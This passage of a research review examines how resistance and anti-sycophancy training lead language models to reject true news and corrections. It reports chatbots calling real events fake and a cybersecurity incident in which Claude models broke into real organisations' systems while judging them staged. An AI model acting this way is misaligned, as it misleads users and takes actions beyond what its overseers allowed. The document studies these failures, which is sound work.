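The main argument that resistance training causes entrenchment starts from this gap. As with the World Cup sentence, a falsehood written for training can later come true. One of Bi and colleagues' examples lists Joe Biden as the United States' head of state, which was true when they published it in 2024. A version altered to name Donald Trump would have been false then but would have become true in January 2025. A model trained to reject that version would therefore reject accurate reports that Trump is president.

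This argument is hard to dispute when the texts are identical, but real news usually differs from an altered passage. Knowledgeable-R1 also trains the model on true documents that contradict it, and a model that refused every correction would lose reward on those. An even mix of true and altered documents therefore prevents the simplest kind of entrenchment, in which the model learns to refuse all corrections.

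It may not prevent a subtler kind. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered only about a quarter of the MC questions correctly from memory. If the training questions were similar, then of every 1,000, half with a true document and half with a false one, about 375 paired a wrong answer from memory with a true document, and about 125 paired a right answer with a false one. Many of the wrong answers were probably guesses, while the right ones were more likely to be high-confidence. A model could therefore score well by keeping its high-confidence answers and giving up the others, without assessing whether the document was true.

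That rule would fail on outdated beliefs, which a model can hold as firmly as true ones. Training would rarely penalize this failure, because the data probably contains few questions where a true document contradicts a firm belief. The model's 69.1% accuracy on questions where the document should correct it may mostly reflect how easily it gives up weak guesses. When its beliefs are firm but outdated, resistance to documents could lower accuracy by much more than three points.

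The published results don't show whether the model learned this rule, because the team doesn't report accuracy by the model's confidence. The team does suggest that training worked quickly because the model could already recognize "high-confidence parametric facts". That remark and the *ClashEval* results on confidence make it plausible that the model learned the rule. The direct test would be to give the model true reports of facts that changed after its training cutoff, and compare its answers with those of the same model before resistance training.

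### Clues that could separate them

The kind of fact being changed could help a model tell true reports from false passages. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) points out that counterfactual test sets often alter facts that don't normally change, for instance by moving the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. This clashes with much else the model knows, such as the UK's part in European football. A model could learn to reject such passages and still accept that a country has a new head of state.

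Training on clumsy alterations, which leave telltale details in the passage, may also do less harm than training on skillful ones. Learning to spot crude swaps does little to make a model reject a well-written news report, but it also does little to help the model detect a well-written forgery.

Dates are a more general clue. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests whether models use them by presenting the same evidence at two dates, one when it is still valid and one after newer findings have replaced it. The score is how often a model gives the old answer at the earlier date minus how often it does so at the later one, so a model that ignored dates would score zero. The study also found that outdated documents could overturn answers that models got right without them, even when the prompt did not tell the models to follow the document. A document's date can therefore be a reason to resist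 it as well as a reason to accept its correction.

A model cannot learn from ConFiQA to use a document's date or source, because GPT-4 wrote the passages and they have no real publisher or publication date. A developer could add publishers and dates, but these would have to correlate with whether the documents were true.

A model should also give weight to agreement among independent sources. In the Knowledgeable-R1 tests, increasing the number of misleading passages from one to eight lowered the trained model's accuracy only from 43.9% to 40.1%. This is a good result when all eight are false. But eight independent news outlets reporting a change of president are much stronger evidence than one, and a model that barely reacts to the number of passages would treat them as about equal. The model with ordinary training reacted just as little, so resistance training doesn't seem to be the cause.

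Some evidence suggests that the gains from Knowledgeable-R1 are specific to its training data. Wang and colleagues tested the method on ConflictQA, which was not part of the training and pairs each question with a supporting passage and a false one. The trained model scored 36.5%, compared with 34.3% for the untrained model. On ConFiQA's MR questions, the method had gained nine points with true documents and 30 with false ones. If the model's resistance transfers this poorly to other false passages, it may not extend to true news either. But the overall score could hide a gain on one kind of passage and a loss on the other.

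### Training a model to follow the document

Developers also have reasons to train in the opposite direction. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that ordinary alignment training, which aims to make models helpful and safe, can lead models to override documents. After such training, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 followed 96.2% of documents that confirmed its view but only 70.1% of those that opposed it. Removing the safety examples from the training data made the model more faithful to documents overall.

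Bi and colleagues wanted models to follow the document because stored knowledge may be outdated or incomplete. On their simpler questions, GPT-4o gave the altered passage's answer 12.1% of the time and the original answer 56.7%. Their method, Context-DPO, trains on pairs of answers to the same question and passage. One is "faithful" and follows the passage, while the other is "stubborn" and states the real fact. The training minimizes this quantity:

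loss = −log σ( b × [ log(P(faithful) / P₀(faithful)) − log(P(stubborn) / P₀(stubborn)) ] )

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and b controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the faithful answer becomes more likely and the stubborn one less likely, relative to the original model.

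On the simpler questions, the rate of giving the passage's false answer rose from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B and from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama 2 7B. In one example, the training rewards the model for naming Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as the United States' head of state. Knowledgeable-R1 uses questions from the same set but does not reward such answers. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored ConFiQA as Bi and colleagues did and found that Qwen3-8B followed the altered passage 19.4% of the time after Knowledgeable-R1 training, down from 27.2%. They count this drop as a failure, though Knowledgeable-R1 was designed to produce it.

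Bi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to check whether Context-DPO had damaged their models. Scores changed little, falling by about two points at most, and they concluded that the training had no negative impact. But the test includes no documents, so it cannot detect the most obvious drawback, which is that a model trained to follow documents will also follow false and outdated ones.

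A model may also fail to learn when a document is relevant. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on questions with false premises, some of which were irrelevant to the answer. The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise. They never did well on the questions where they should have ignored the premise and answered from memory, even though these were as common in training as the others.

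## Facts that changed after training ended

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tests how models treat real news, which experiments with swapped names and invented passages can't show. The team collected 225 facts that changed after the tested models' training cutoffs, including sports transfers, deaths, companies' quarterly revenues, new senior executives and new wording on US drug labels. Each fact has an outdated answer and a current one, so the team could tell outdated beliefs from other mistakes.

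### Most of the news gets through

The team used only changes that took effect after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff reported for any of the models, and left out any announced before that month. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and five open models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. For each question, every model got the same saved list of ten search results and could open the pages behind them. The list always included a page with the current answer, and every prompt stated the date.

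In one task, the models judged whether statements were accurate. Half the statements gave the current answer and half gave the outdated one. The accuracy figures exclude cases where a model declined to judge.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Searches in which it opened no page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6% | 89.6% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% | 13.4% |
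| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% | 93.1% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1% | 92.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.7% | 77.2% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 47.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4% | 85.4% | 76.0% |

Without search, the models did about as well as guessing. Search raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points, so they do not refuse all corrections.

Across all tasks, the models gave an outdated answer in 6.4% of the episodes in which they opened no page and in 1.3% of those in which they cited a page they had opened. Part of this gap comes from differences between models, since Gemma and Qwen opened the fewest pages and also misjudged more statements. The search results also contributed to the gap. In sports, 72% of result lists showed the player's new club in a snippet (the short extract under each result), and 70% showed the old one. Open models that relied on sports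 snippets gave the old club 20.2% of the time.

One mistake Luna made with OpenAI's own search tool shows how this happens. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, got 18 results and opened none of them. It then replied that Chriss was the chief executive, citing an outdated article on the site.

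Luna relied on an old source here and didn't distrust any. Its search for Chriss by name had made such a source easier to find. Relying on snippets often works, though. With the same search tool, Luna judged 97.5% of the statements correctly, even though it opened no page in 54% of episodes.

### Giving the model the page

To test whether reading would have prevented the mistakes, Walters and colleagues asked three models to judge 50 statements that named an athlete's former club. The models judged them under three conditions: without any evidence, with the list of search results, and with the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often each model accepted the outdated statement. The totals vary because the models sometimes returned nothing.

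| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma made no mistakes when it was given the page, and in all 14 of its failures with search, it hadn't opened any pages. If its mistakes had come from rejecting the news as false, giving it the page would have made little difference.

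Qwen accepted only one outdated statement without evidence but 16 with search results, so memory alone can't explain its errors. Old snippets may have misled it, and so may the current page, because an athlete's page usually lists former clubs. Kortukov and colleagues had found that models are more likely to give an outdated answer if it appears in the passage.

A model can also read a page and lose track of what it was looking for. In another task, models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts about a person or a drug. Repeating the whole prompt after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures. A model that had judged the page false would have had little reason to change its answer on seeing the question again.

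### When the old answer still wins

The team examined the model's layers, the successive steps that turn a text into a prediction of the next word, to see what happens when the model processes the page but still gives the old answer. A technique called the logit lens converts the model's state at any layer into scores for possible next words.

The researchers used real transfers, such as Anthony Gordon's move from Newcastle United to Barcelona. The prompt listed some facts about Gordon, including the outdated claim that he played for Newcastle, and asked for his current club. A second version added his current Wikipedia page. The researchers compared the two to measure how much the page raised the new club's score and lowered the old club's. The table gives the average changes over the upper third of the layers. The sizes of the scores can be compared only within a model.

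| Model | New club, when the model updated | Old club, when the model updated | New club, when it failed to | Old club, when it failed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +19.0 | −21.2 | +5.7 | −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.3 | −2.4 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | +9.5 | −7.4 | +3.4 | −2.4 |

The page raised the new club's score even when the model still answered with the old club. In Qwen and gpt-oss-20b, the new club typically led for part of the upper layers before the old one overtook it near the end. In Gemma, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

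Walters and colleagues conclude that the models failed because they didn't suppress the old answer enough. The evidence is clearest in Gemma, where the page barely lowered the old club's score. In the other two models, the rise in the new club's score shrank almost as much as the fall in the old club's by this measure, though a second technique, the Jacobian lens, shows a larger difference. The prompt also stated the old club, so the page contradicted another claim in the context as well as the model's memory. The team observed the scores but didn't alter them to test whether they caused the answer.

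A model may therefore give a stale answer for at least three reasons. It may not have read the page, it may have read it but given more weight to the old answer, or it may have read it and judged it false. Only in the third case has the model distrusted its source. Layer scores can't show whether this happened, because when the model gives the old answer, they look much the same whether or not it judged the page false.

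The right training depends on the cause of the error. A developer who saw Luna's answer about PayPal and concluded that the model was too resistant to documents might train it to defer to them more. That training wouldn't teach the model to open the right page, and it might make the model accept outdated articles even more readily.

### Two versions of a fact in memory

A model can also give an outdated answer even when it has the newer one in its weights. Training text covers many years, so a model may have learned the names of both a former prime minister and the current one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this on 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata. The offices included heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches.

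The team compared the probabilities that four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave to the old and new names when the question had no date and when it began with words such as "As of 2021". Without a date, the models preferred the old name in 53% to 54% of all cases. In most of these, the model had not learned the new name well or still preferred the old one when the question had a date. After the team excluded names that a model had not learned well enough, the model preferred the old name without a date and the new one with it in 4% to 10% of the remaining cases. For heads of state, the figure reached 23.5% in one model.

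In these conflicts, putting a date before the ordinary question made the model switch to the new name 61% to 81% of the time. Instructing it to give the most up-to-date fact worked only 15% to 42% of the time. The date's success is less surprising because the team counted a case as a conflict only if a differently worded date had already made the model give the new name.

Hossain and colleagues also copied the model's internal state from the dated question into the undated one, at a single layer. At the best layer, this switched the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts, which suggests that the preference for the old name depends on a limited part of the model. They couldn't reliably predict which questions would cause a conflict, and a detector trained to do so did little better than chance.

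These results concern relative probabilities, and the models often didn't name anyone when they could write freely. But all four were base models, which had not gone through post-training, so resistance training can't have caused their preference for old names. The models may have preferred the old names because those had more years to appear in the training text, though Hossain and colleagues didn't test this directly.

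Giving a model the current date can't help it recall a fact from after its training cutoff, because that fact isn't in its weights. A user who sees only the name of a former prime minister may not be able to tell whether the model never learned the new one's name or learned it but failed to recall it.

### What year the model thinks it is

A model needs the current date to judge how outdated its beliefs may be. Developers often put the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that a model can repeat this date without otherwise adopting it.

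Researchers used two methods to measure which year a language model treats as the present. They asked the model for the current year directly, and they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", to see whether it continued in the past tense. In the second method, the implied current year was the first year for which the present or future tense was more likely than the past. Across 13 base models, the implied year was off from the actual end of the training data by only about ten months on average.

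Models seem to learn the year implied by their verb tenses and the year they state at different stages of training. The implied year comes from the original training text. In OLMo 2, an open model, it shifted to a later year when the second stage of that training introduced different data. The stated year comes mostly from the later fine-tuning. When researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning data, the model's stated year became 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

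The researchers put various years from 1900 to 2250 in the system prompt. A small OLMo 2 model, fine-tuned for prompts that include a year, gave the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Larger models varied widely. Qwen3.5 9B and 27B both gave the right year every time, but their tenses matched it in 1% and 53% of cases, respectively. Editing the model's weights moved the implied year but left the stated year almost unchanged.

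Most of these years are far from any date a user would truthfully give, and only an exact match counted, so the low scores exaggerate the difficulty for a model that is a year or two out of date. The small OLMo model's tenses implied 2029 when its prompt gave that year, but 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether the implied year affects how a model treats news. Their results show, however, that a correct answer to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that the model takes the date into account elsewhere.

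### Models that call the news fake

The clearest signs of disbelief come from anecdotes in which a model explained why it rejected the evidence. A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, describes an early case from spring 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in the user's system clock. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologized and then placed 3 April 2025 about a year in the future.

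The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a longer argument with Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, the day before its release in November 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and Google search results from 2025, and it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes Karpathy as saying that the model pointed out "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. He then noticed that he had not turned on its search tool. Once he did, Gemini looked up the headlines, accepted that they were true and apologized.

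Some of this suspicion was reasonable, because all the evidence came from one user, people do forge screenshots, and the model couldn't check. But real Wikipedia entries contain no signs of forgery, so the model invented the giveaways. It was already treating the material as fake and interpreted the details to fit. It accepted much the same information only when its own search tool returned it, which suggests that the source mattered more than the content.

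Search doesn't always remove the doubt. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in a summary of its reasoning, it treated the 2026 dates on the news pages as suspicious and considered whether the pages might be satire or come from an alternate reality. On another question, it reasoned that its search results were probably simulated and that it was being tested, and it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence. The user reported that Gemini nearly always reached a sensible answer, but spent much of its effort treating the present as hypothetical.

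Two chatbots failed more publicly after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. Hours after the capture, Wired asked the free, default versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces the two wrong replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or social media misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity, a search service that promises real-time answers, said that no credible reporting supported the question's premise. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

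Wired attributed the errors to old training data. The version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this explanation. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the researchers blamed an inconsistent system for deciding when to search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so, by CJR's account, had used less computing power on it.

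ChatGPT and Perplexity therefore seem to have failed mainly because they didn't check for recent news. Even without checking, a model's reply can include a warning that its information may be out of date, but ChatGPT's reply called a true event a misunderstanding. That reply resembled the debunkings that NewsGuard counted as successes in its propaganda test. A model can't distinguish propaganda from recent news using the question alone.

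Instructions can also make a model disbelieve what it sees. In a set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, attributed the mistake to the false statement in the prompt. It also noted that one model, Claude Mythos 5, took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that they were staged. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic instead attributed the mistake to reasoning biased toward continuing the task, and found no single root cause for that bias. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received, one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems.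 During the incident, the model had clearly recognized signs that the systems were real in only 1% of its steps. Mythos 5 did abandon a planned attack on one server after reading an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet. Because the false belief started with the instructions, the case doesn't show a model defending its stored knowledge, though an outdated sense of the year seems to have helped sustain the belief.

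### Is resistance training to blame?

None of these accounts shows that resistance training caused the disbelief. Old training data, a missing search tool and a faulty decision about when to search explain much of what happened to Karpathy and Wired. They don't fully explain why Gemini invented signs of forgery, or why it kept doubting results it had found itself.

Users discussing Gemini's behavior have suggested that it is a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to take control of a model that reads it. A model taught to suspect such text might also suspect surprising news, but nobody in that discussion tested the idea. Training on altered passages could have a similar effect, since a true report can look like an altered one. The behavior may also arise without special training. Ordinary training text written before 2025 mostly mentions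 2026 in forecasts and fiction, so a model could learn from it that a story set in 2026 is probably not a news report.

Evidence on how often current models do this is incomplete. The most systematic evidence from 2026 comes from tests by Walters and colleagues, which found few outdated answers from the stronger models but didn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or any version of Gemini. In April 2026 the personal blog In That Howling Infinite published *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a long dispute with a chatbot about Maduro's capture. The post suggests that the problem continued after January, though a single conversation can't show how common it was. Anthropic reports that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training, but that test covers biased reasoning in general rather than disbelief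 in recent news.

In February 2026, Gemini named the right official after considering whether the news was satire. Tests that score only the final answer would also miss this kind of doubt. To detect it, a tester would have to read the model's reasoning as well, or ask the model to estimate the probability that the report is true.

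## Training a model to withstand users, and the corrections it then refuses

A user who contradicts a model usually gives it less evidence than a document does. Often the user just asks "are you sure?" and offers no source, date or argument. Anti-sycophancy training teaches a model to keep a correct answer under such pressure. Several teams have measured how models trained this way respond when the user is right.

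### How the training works

Developers can simply tell a model to stand firm. One prompt that Shapira and colleagues tried includes the sentence "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back." Such instructions may not be enough. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told the small open model Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but the model gave up right answers about as often as before.

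Training uses example dialogues. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for Brendan Canty's occupation and the model correctly answers that he is a musician. The user doubts this without giving a reason, and the model changes its answer to poet. The developer wants it to stay with musician. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reply the developer wants. Preference optimization, which Context-DPO used to make models follow documents, makes a good reply more likely relative to a bad one.

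Much of a model's sycophancy appears before it is trained on human preferences, the stage researchers often blame. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward.

Some researchers add training examples in which the user is right, to keep the model from refusing every correction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes 1,000 preference pairs built from trivia questions. For each question, a user proposes a wrong answer in one prompt and the right answer in another, and the training favors disagreeing with the wrong answer and agreeing with the right one.

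The two prompts differ only in the user's answer, however, so the model can tell them apart only by checking that answer against its stored knowledge. If that knowledge were out of date, the same check would lead the model to reject a correct answer.

### Refusing more than half of true corrections

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still accept true corrections after anti-sycophancy training. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly, the user suggested the right answer while admitting to being unsure. Models fine-tuned to disagree with false claims accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

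The table compares this with other methods, including SMART, the team's own. The ranges cover three open 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The last column shows how often the models answered correctly when the question contained a false claim.

| Method | Accepted a true correction | Right despite a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No training, told to reason step by step | 60.9–75.2% | 4.2–9.3% |
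| Fine-tuning to disagree with false claims | 27.4–46.7% | 20.1–23.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 35.9–50.2% | 28.0–37.0% |
| SMART | 64.8–79.6% | 42.6–50.3% |

Beigi and colleagues give no acceptance rate for models without extra training or instructions, so the effect of fine-tuning is hard to isolate. The closest comparison is the model that was told to reason step by step but not fine-tuned. It accepted most true corrections but also most false claims, so it probably accepted some of the true ones out of sycophancy. Rejecting a correction is also not always bad reasoning, because an unsure user's unsupported claim is weak evidence. Even so, the fine-tuned models refused more than half of the true corrections and still gave the right answer only about a fifth of the time when the question contained a false claim.

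SMART trains the reasoning that leads to the answer. In its first stage, the model explores many lines of reasoning about each dialogue, and branches more widely at points where it is less certain how to continue. A program scores each step:

progress = uncertainty about the right answer before the step − uncertainty after it

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over many answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for the total progress its steps make, plus one point if the final answer is right.

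The user is wrong in both kinds of training case that Beigi and colleagues define, so models trained with SMART apparently learned to accept true corrections without practicing on any. Models trained with GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, accepted far fewer, which suggests that SMART's rewards for useful steps made the difference. How well SMART-trained models resisted mistaken challenges still depended partly on wording. After SMART training, Llama 2 was right 51.6% of the time when the user challenged a correct answer in the usual way, but 38.9% of the time when the user phrased the challenge differently. Without the training, it was right 12.4% of the time.

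### Training in one direction or both

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compared models trained only to resist persuasion with models trained both to resist and to accept it. The training examples came from two small models debating trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic, appeal to emotion or resist the other side, which produced a branching tree of possible conversations.

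Each reply earned a point if it stated the right answer, and another for every right answer further along its branches. The team paired replies that gave different answers to the same message, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. Some pairs rewarded a model for holding firm and others for giving way. Pairs that rewarded holding firm were more common, so the team discarded some of them for balanced training.

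In half of the test dialogues, the model's side had the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the other speaker was right.

| Model | Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
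| Llama 3.1 8B | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training cut the 70B model's acceptance of right answers from 61.5% to 13.7%, but resistance to correction may not explain the whole drop. In some runs, the trained model refused to answer questions at all, and its average accuracy before any challenge fell from 73.1% to 43.9%. A model that won't answer fails both parts of the test, which measure whether it keeps right answers and whether it accepts them. The smaller models give clearer evidence of resistance. They became much better at keeping right answers, so they were evidently still answering, yet they accepted only about a fifth of the right answers offered to them.

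Balanced training raised the 70B model's acceptance to 68.7%. It also cut the rate at which the model adopted misinformation from 60.8% to 22.7% on a separate test in which an adversary argues for false claims. Resist-only training cut that rate further, to 15.1%, so a developer who ran only this test would have chosen the worse model.

Signal detection theory separates a model's threshold for changing its answer from its ability to tell when it should, which d′ measures. If each failure in the table counts as choosing the wrong one of two answers, Llama 3.1 8B had a d′ of −0.4 before training. The negative value means that the model gave way to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Resist-only training raised the threshold and lowered d′ to −0.7, while balanced training raised d′ to 0.6.

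### When the right answer is news

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied how the balanced version of Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to switch answers. Of the six features of each dialogue they tested, only two significantly helped predict its decisions: how probable the model found its own answer and how probable it found the rival one. Those two features predicted 95.9% of the decisions. How confident the speakers sounded had no significant effect, and once the model's probabilities were taken into account, neither did whether the rival answer was true.

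For trivia, adopting the likelier answer is a good rule. The right answers were in circulation long before training, and a model that fails to produce one may still assign it a higher probability than a wrong one. The rule may fail on facts that postdate training, although this is an inference that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not test. Suppose a model trained before March 2026 answers that Alex Chriss runs PayPal, and a user says that Enrique Lores now does. Nothing in the model's weights connects Lores with the job, so the model may assign his name no higher probability than one the user made up. Under the rule, the model would keep Chriss. It could still score well on a balanced test, since questions about old facts would not reveal the problem.

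Evidence in the context may prevent this. When Walters and colleagues gave models a current Wikipedia page, the score of an athlete's new club rose, so a user who supplied a news report might make Lores the more likely answer. The 95.9% figure would also mean less if the probabilities came from a model that had already read the debate, because they would already reflect the other side's argument.

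### Pressure without evidence, and evidence

Ma and colleagues tested pressure and evidence separately, on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A model first answers a question by itself. The follow-up message then either proposes a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?", or supplies a note that supports the right answer. This gives two rates:

- **Unsupported yielding:** the share of initially right answers that become wrong after pressure.
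- **Rational updating:** the share of initially wrong answers that become right after the note.

The user presented the same text either as a reference note or as a personal opinion beginning "I think".

Before training, three of the models gave up 50% to 74% of their right answers on average, and Qwen3-8B gave up 17%. With the reference note, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their errors. Presenting the note as the user's opinion lowered that by 7 to 15 points. Some drop is reasonable, since a user's opinion is usually weaker evidence than a reference work. It makes less sense for algebra problems, where the note was a worked solution that is equally valid whoever presents it. On those problems, Gemma 3 4B corrected 75.9% of its errors when the solution was presented as a reference note and 51.9% when it was presented as the user's opinion.

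The team then used preference optimization to train each model to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B changed, in percentage points. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA covers people, places and creative works, EX-FEVER contains claims to judge as true or false, and AQuA consists of algebra problems.

| Questions | Training | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's version |
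|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resist | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Resist | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Resist | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Resist | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

The worst result came from resistance training on EX-FEVER, where yielding fell by 32.9 points but updating fell by between 48.9 and 53.7 points. On the half of the data used for training, the original model had yielded 91.2% of the time and updated on 79.9% of reference notes. If its rates were similar on the test half, the trained model responded to pressure more readily than to evidence, still yielding to bare pressure in more than half of cases but accepting the reference note in only about a quarter.

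On PopQA, the same training reduced yielding and improved updating, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But Gemma's updating fell there by 3.4 points with the reference note and 15.7 with the user's version, while its yielding fell by 41.6 points. Llama 3.2 3B avoided any loss in updating only on TruthfulQA, and Gemma only on AQuA.

The three models that learned to resist got worse at updating in nine of 12 combinations of model and question set. This count treats any loss as a trade-off, including some tiny ones. The TruthfulQA test had only 120 questions, so Llama 3.1's three-point loss on it amounts to about two answers.

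Resistance training made Qwen3, which had yielded least to begin with, yield more on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. When Ma and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning on the same good replies, Qwen3's yielding fell slightly on three of the four sets, so the training method was at least part of the problem.

Training models both to resist pressure from users and to accept corrections had mixed results. It removed the trade-off for Llama 3.1 on EX-FEVER, where the model kept most of its new resistance and accepted corrections at least as often as before training. But on AQuA, the same model became more likely to give in to users. Llama 3.2's rate of accepting corrections fell by 24.3 points on EX-FEVER with the reference note, and Qwen3 had trade-offs on three of its four question sets. In all, seven of 16 combinations showed a trade-off.

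In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) had more success with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about sound recordings. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, three-quarters of which taught it to hold firm and one-quarter to accept a correction. Afterwards it gave up fewer right answers and accepted more corrections. At least for this model, then, it may be enough for a minority of the training examples to be users' corrections.

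In Ma and colleagues' test, the notes always supported the right answer and the pressure always pushed toward a wrong one. A model could therefore do well by trusting anything that looks like a reference note, without judging whether it is true, so even a perfect score would not show that the model could resist a forged document.

### Giving the model room to reconsider

Letting a model write more before it settles on an answer can also change the result. Lee asked four open models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When its reply was limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%.

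Out of 1,000 questions, the longer replies fixed about 147 wrong answers and spoiled about 90 right ones, a net gain of 57. Training that stopped the model from ever changing its answer would remove the 90 errors, but it would also lose the 147 corrections. Lee gives a general rule for when such challenges help:

share of first answers that are right < c / (c + k)

Here c is the rate at which the model corrects wrong answers and k the rate at which it abandons right ones. For Qwen3-4B the limit was 76%, and 66% of its first answers were right. A more accurate model has more right answers it could abandon, so a challenge is less likely to help it.

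The user supplied no evidence, so these corrections came from the model's own reasoning. Lee took the first answer directly from the model's probabilities, before it had reasoned. Part of the gain may therefore come from the chance to reason, and a model that had reasoned carefully before answering might gain less.

### Shared parts inside the model

Ma and colleagues looked inside their models for the cause of the trade-off. For each neuron and each attention head (a component that carries information between parts of the text), they estimated how far its response to the follow-up message shifted the model between the right answer and a wrong one. They then compared the 50 neurons that mattered most for yielding with the 50 that mattered most for updating, and did the same for attention heads. On TruthfulQA, the two neuron lists shared 32 to 45 entries and the two attention head lists shared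 26 to 35, depending on the model, while lists drawn at random would share almost none.

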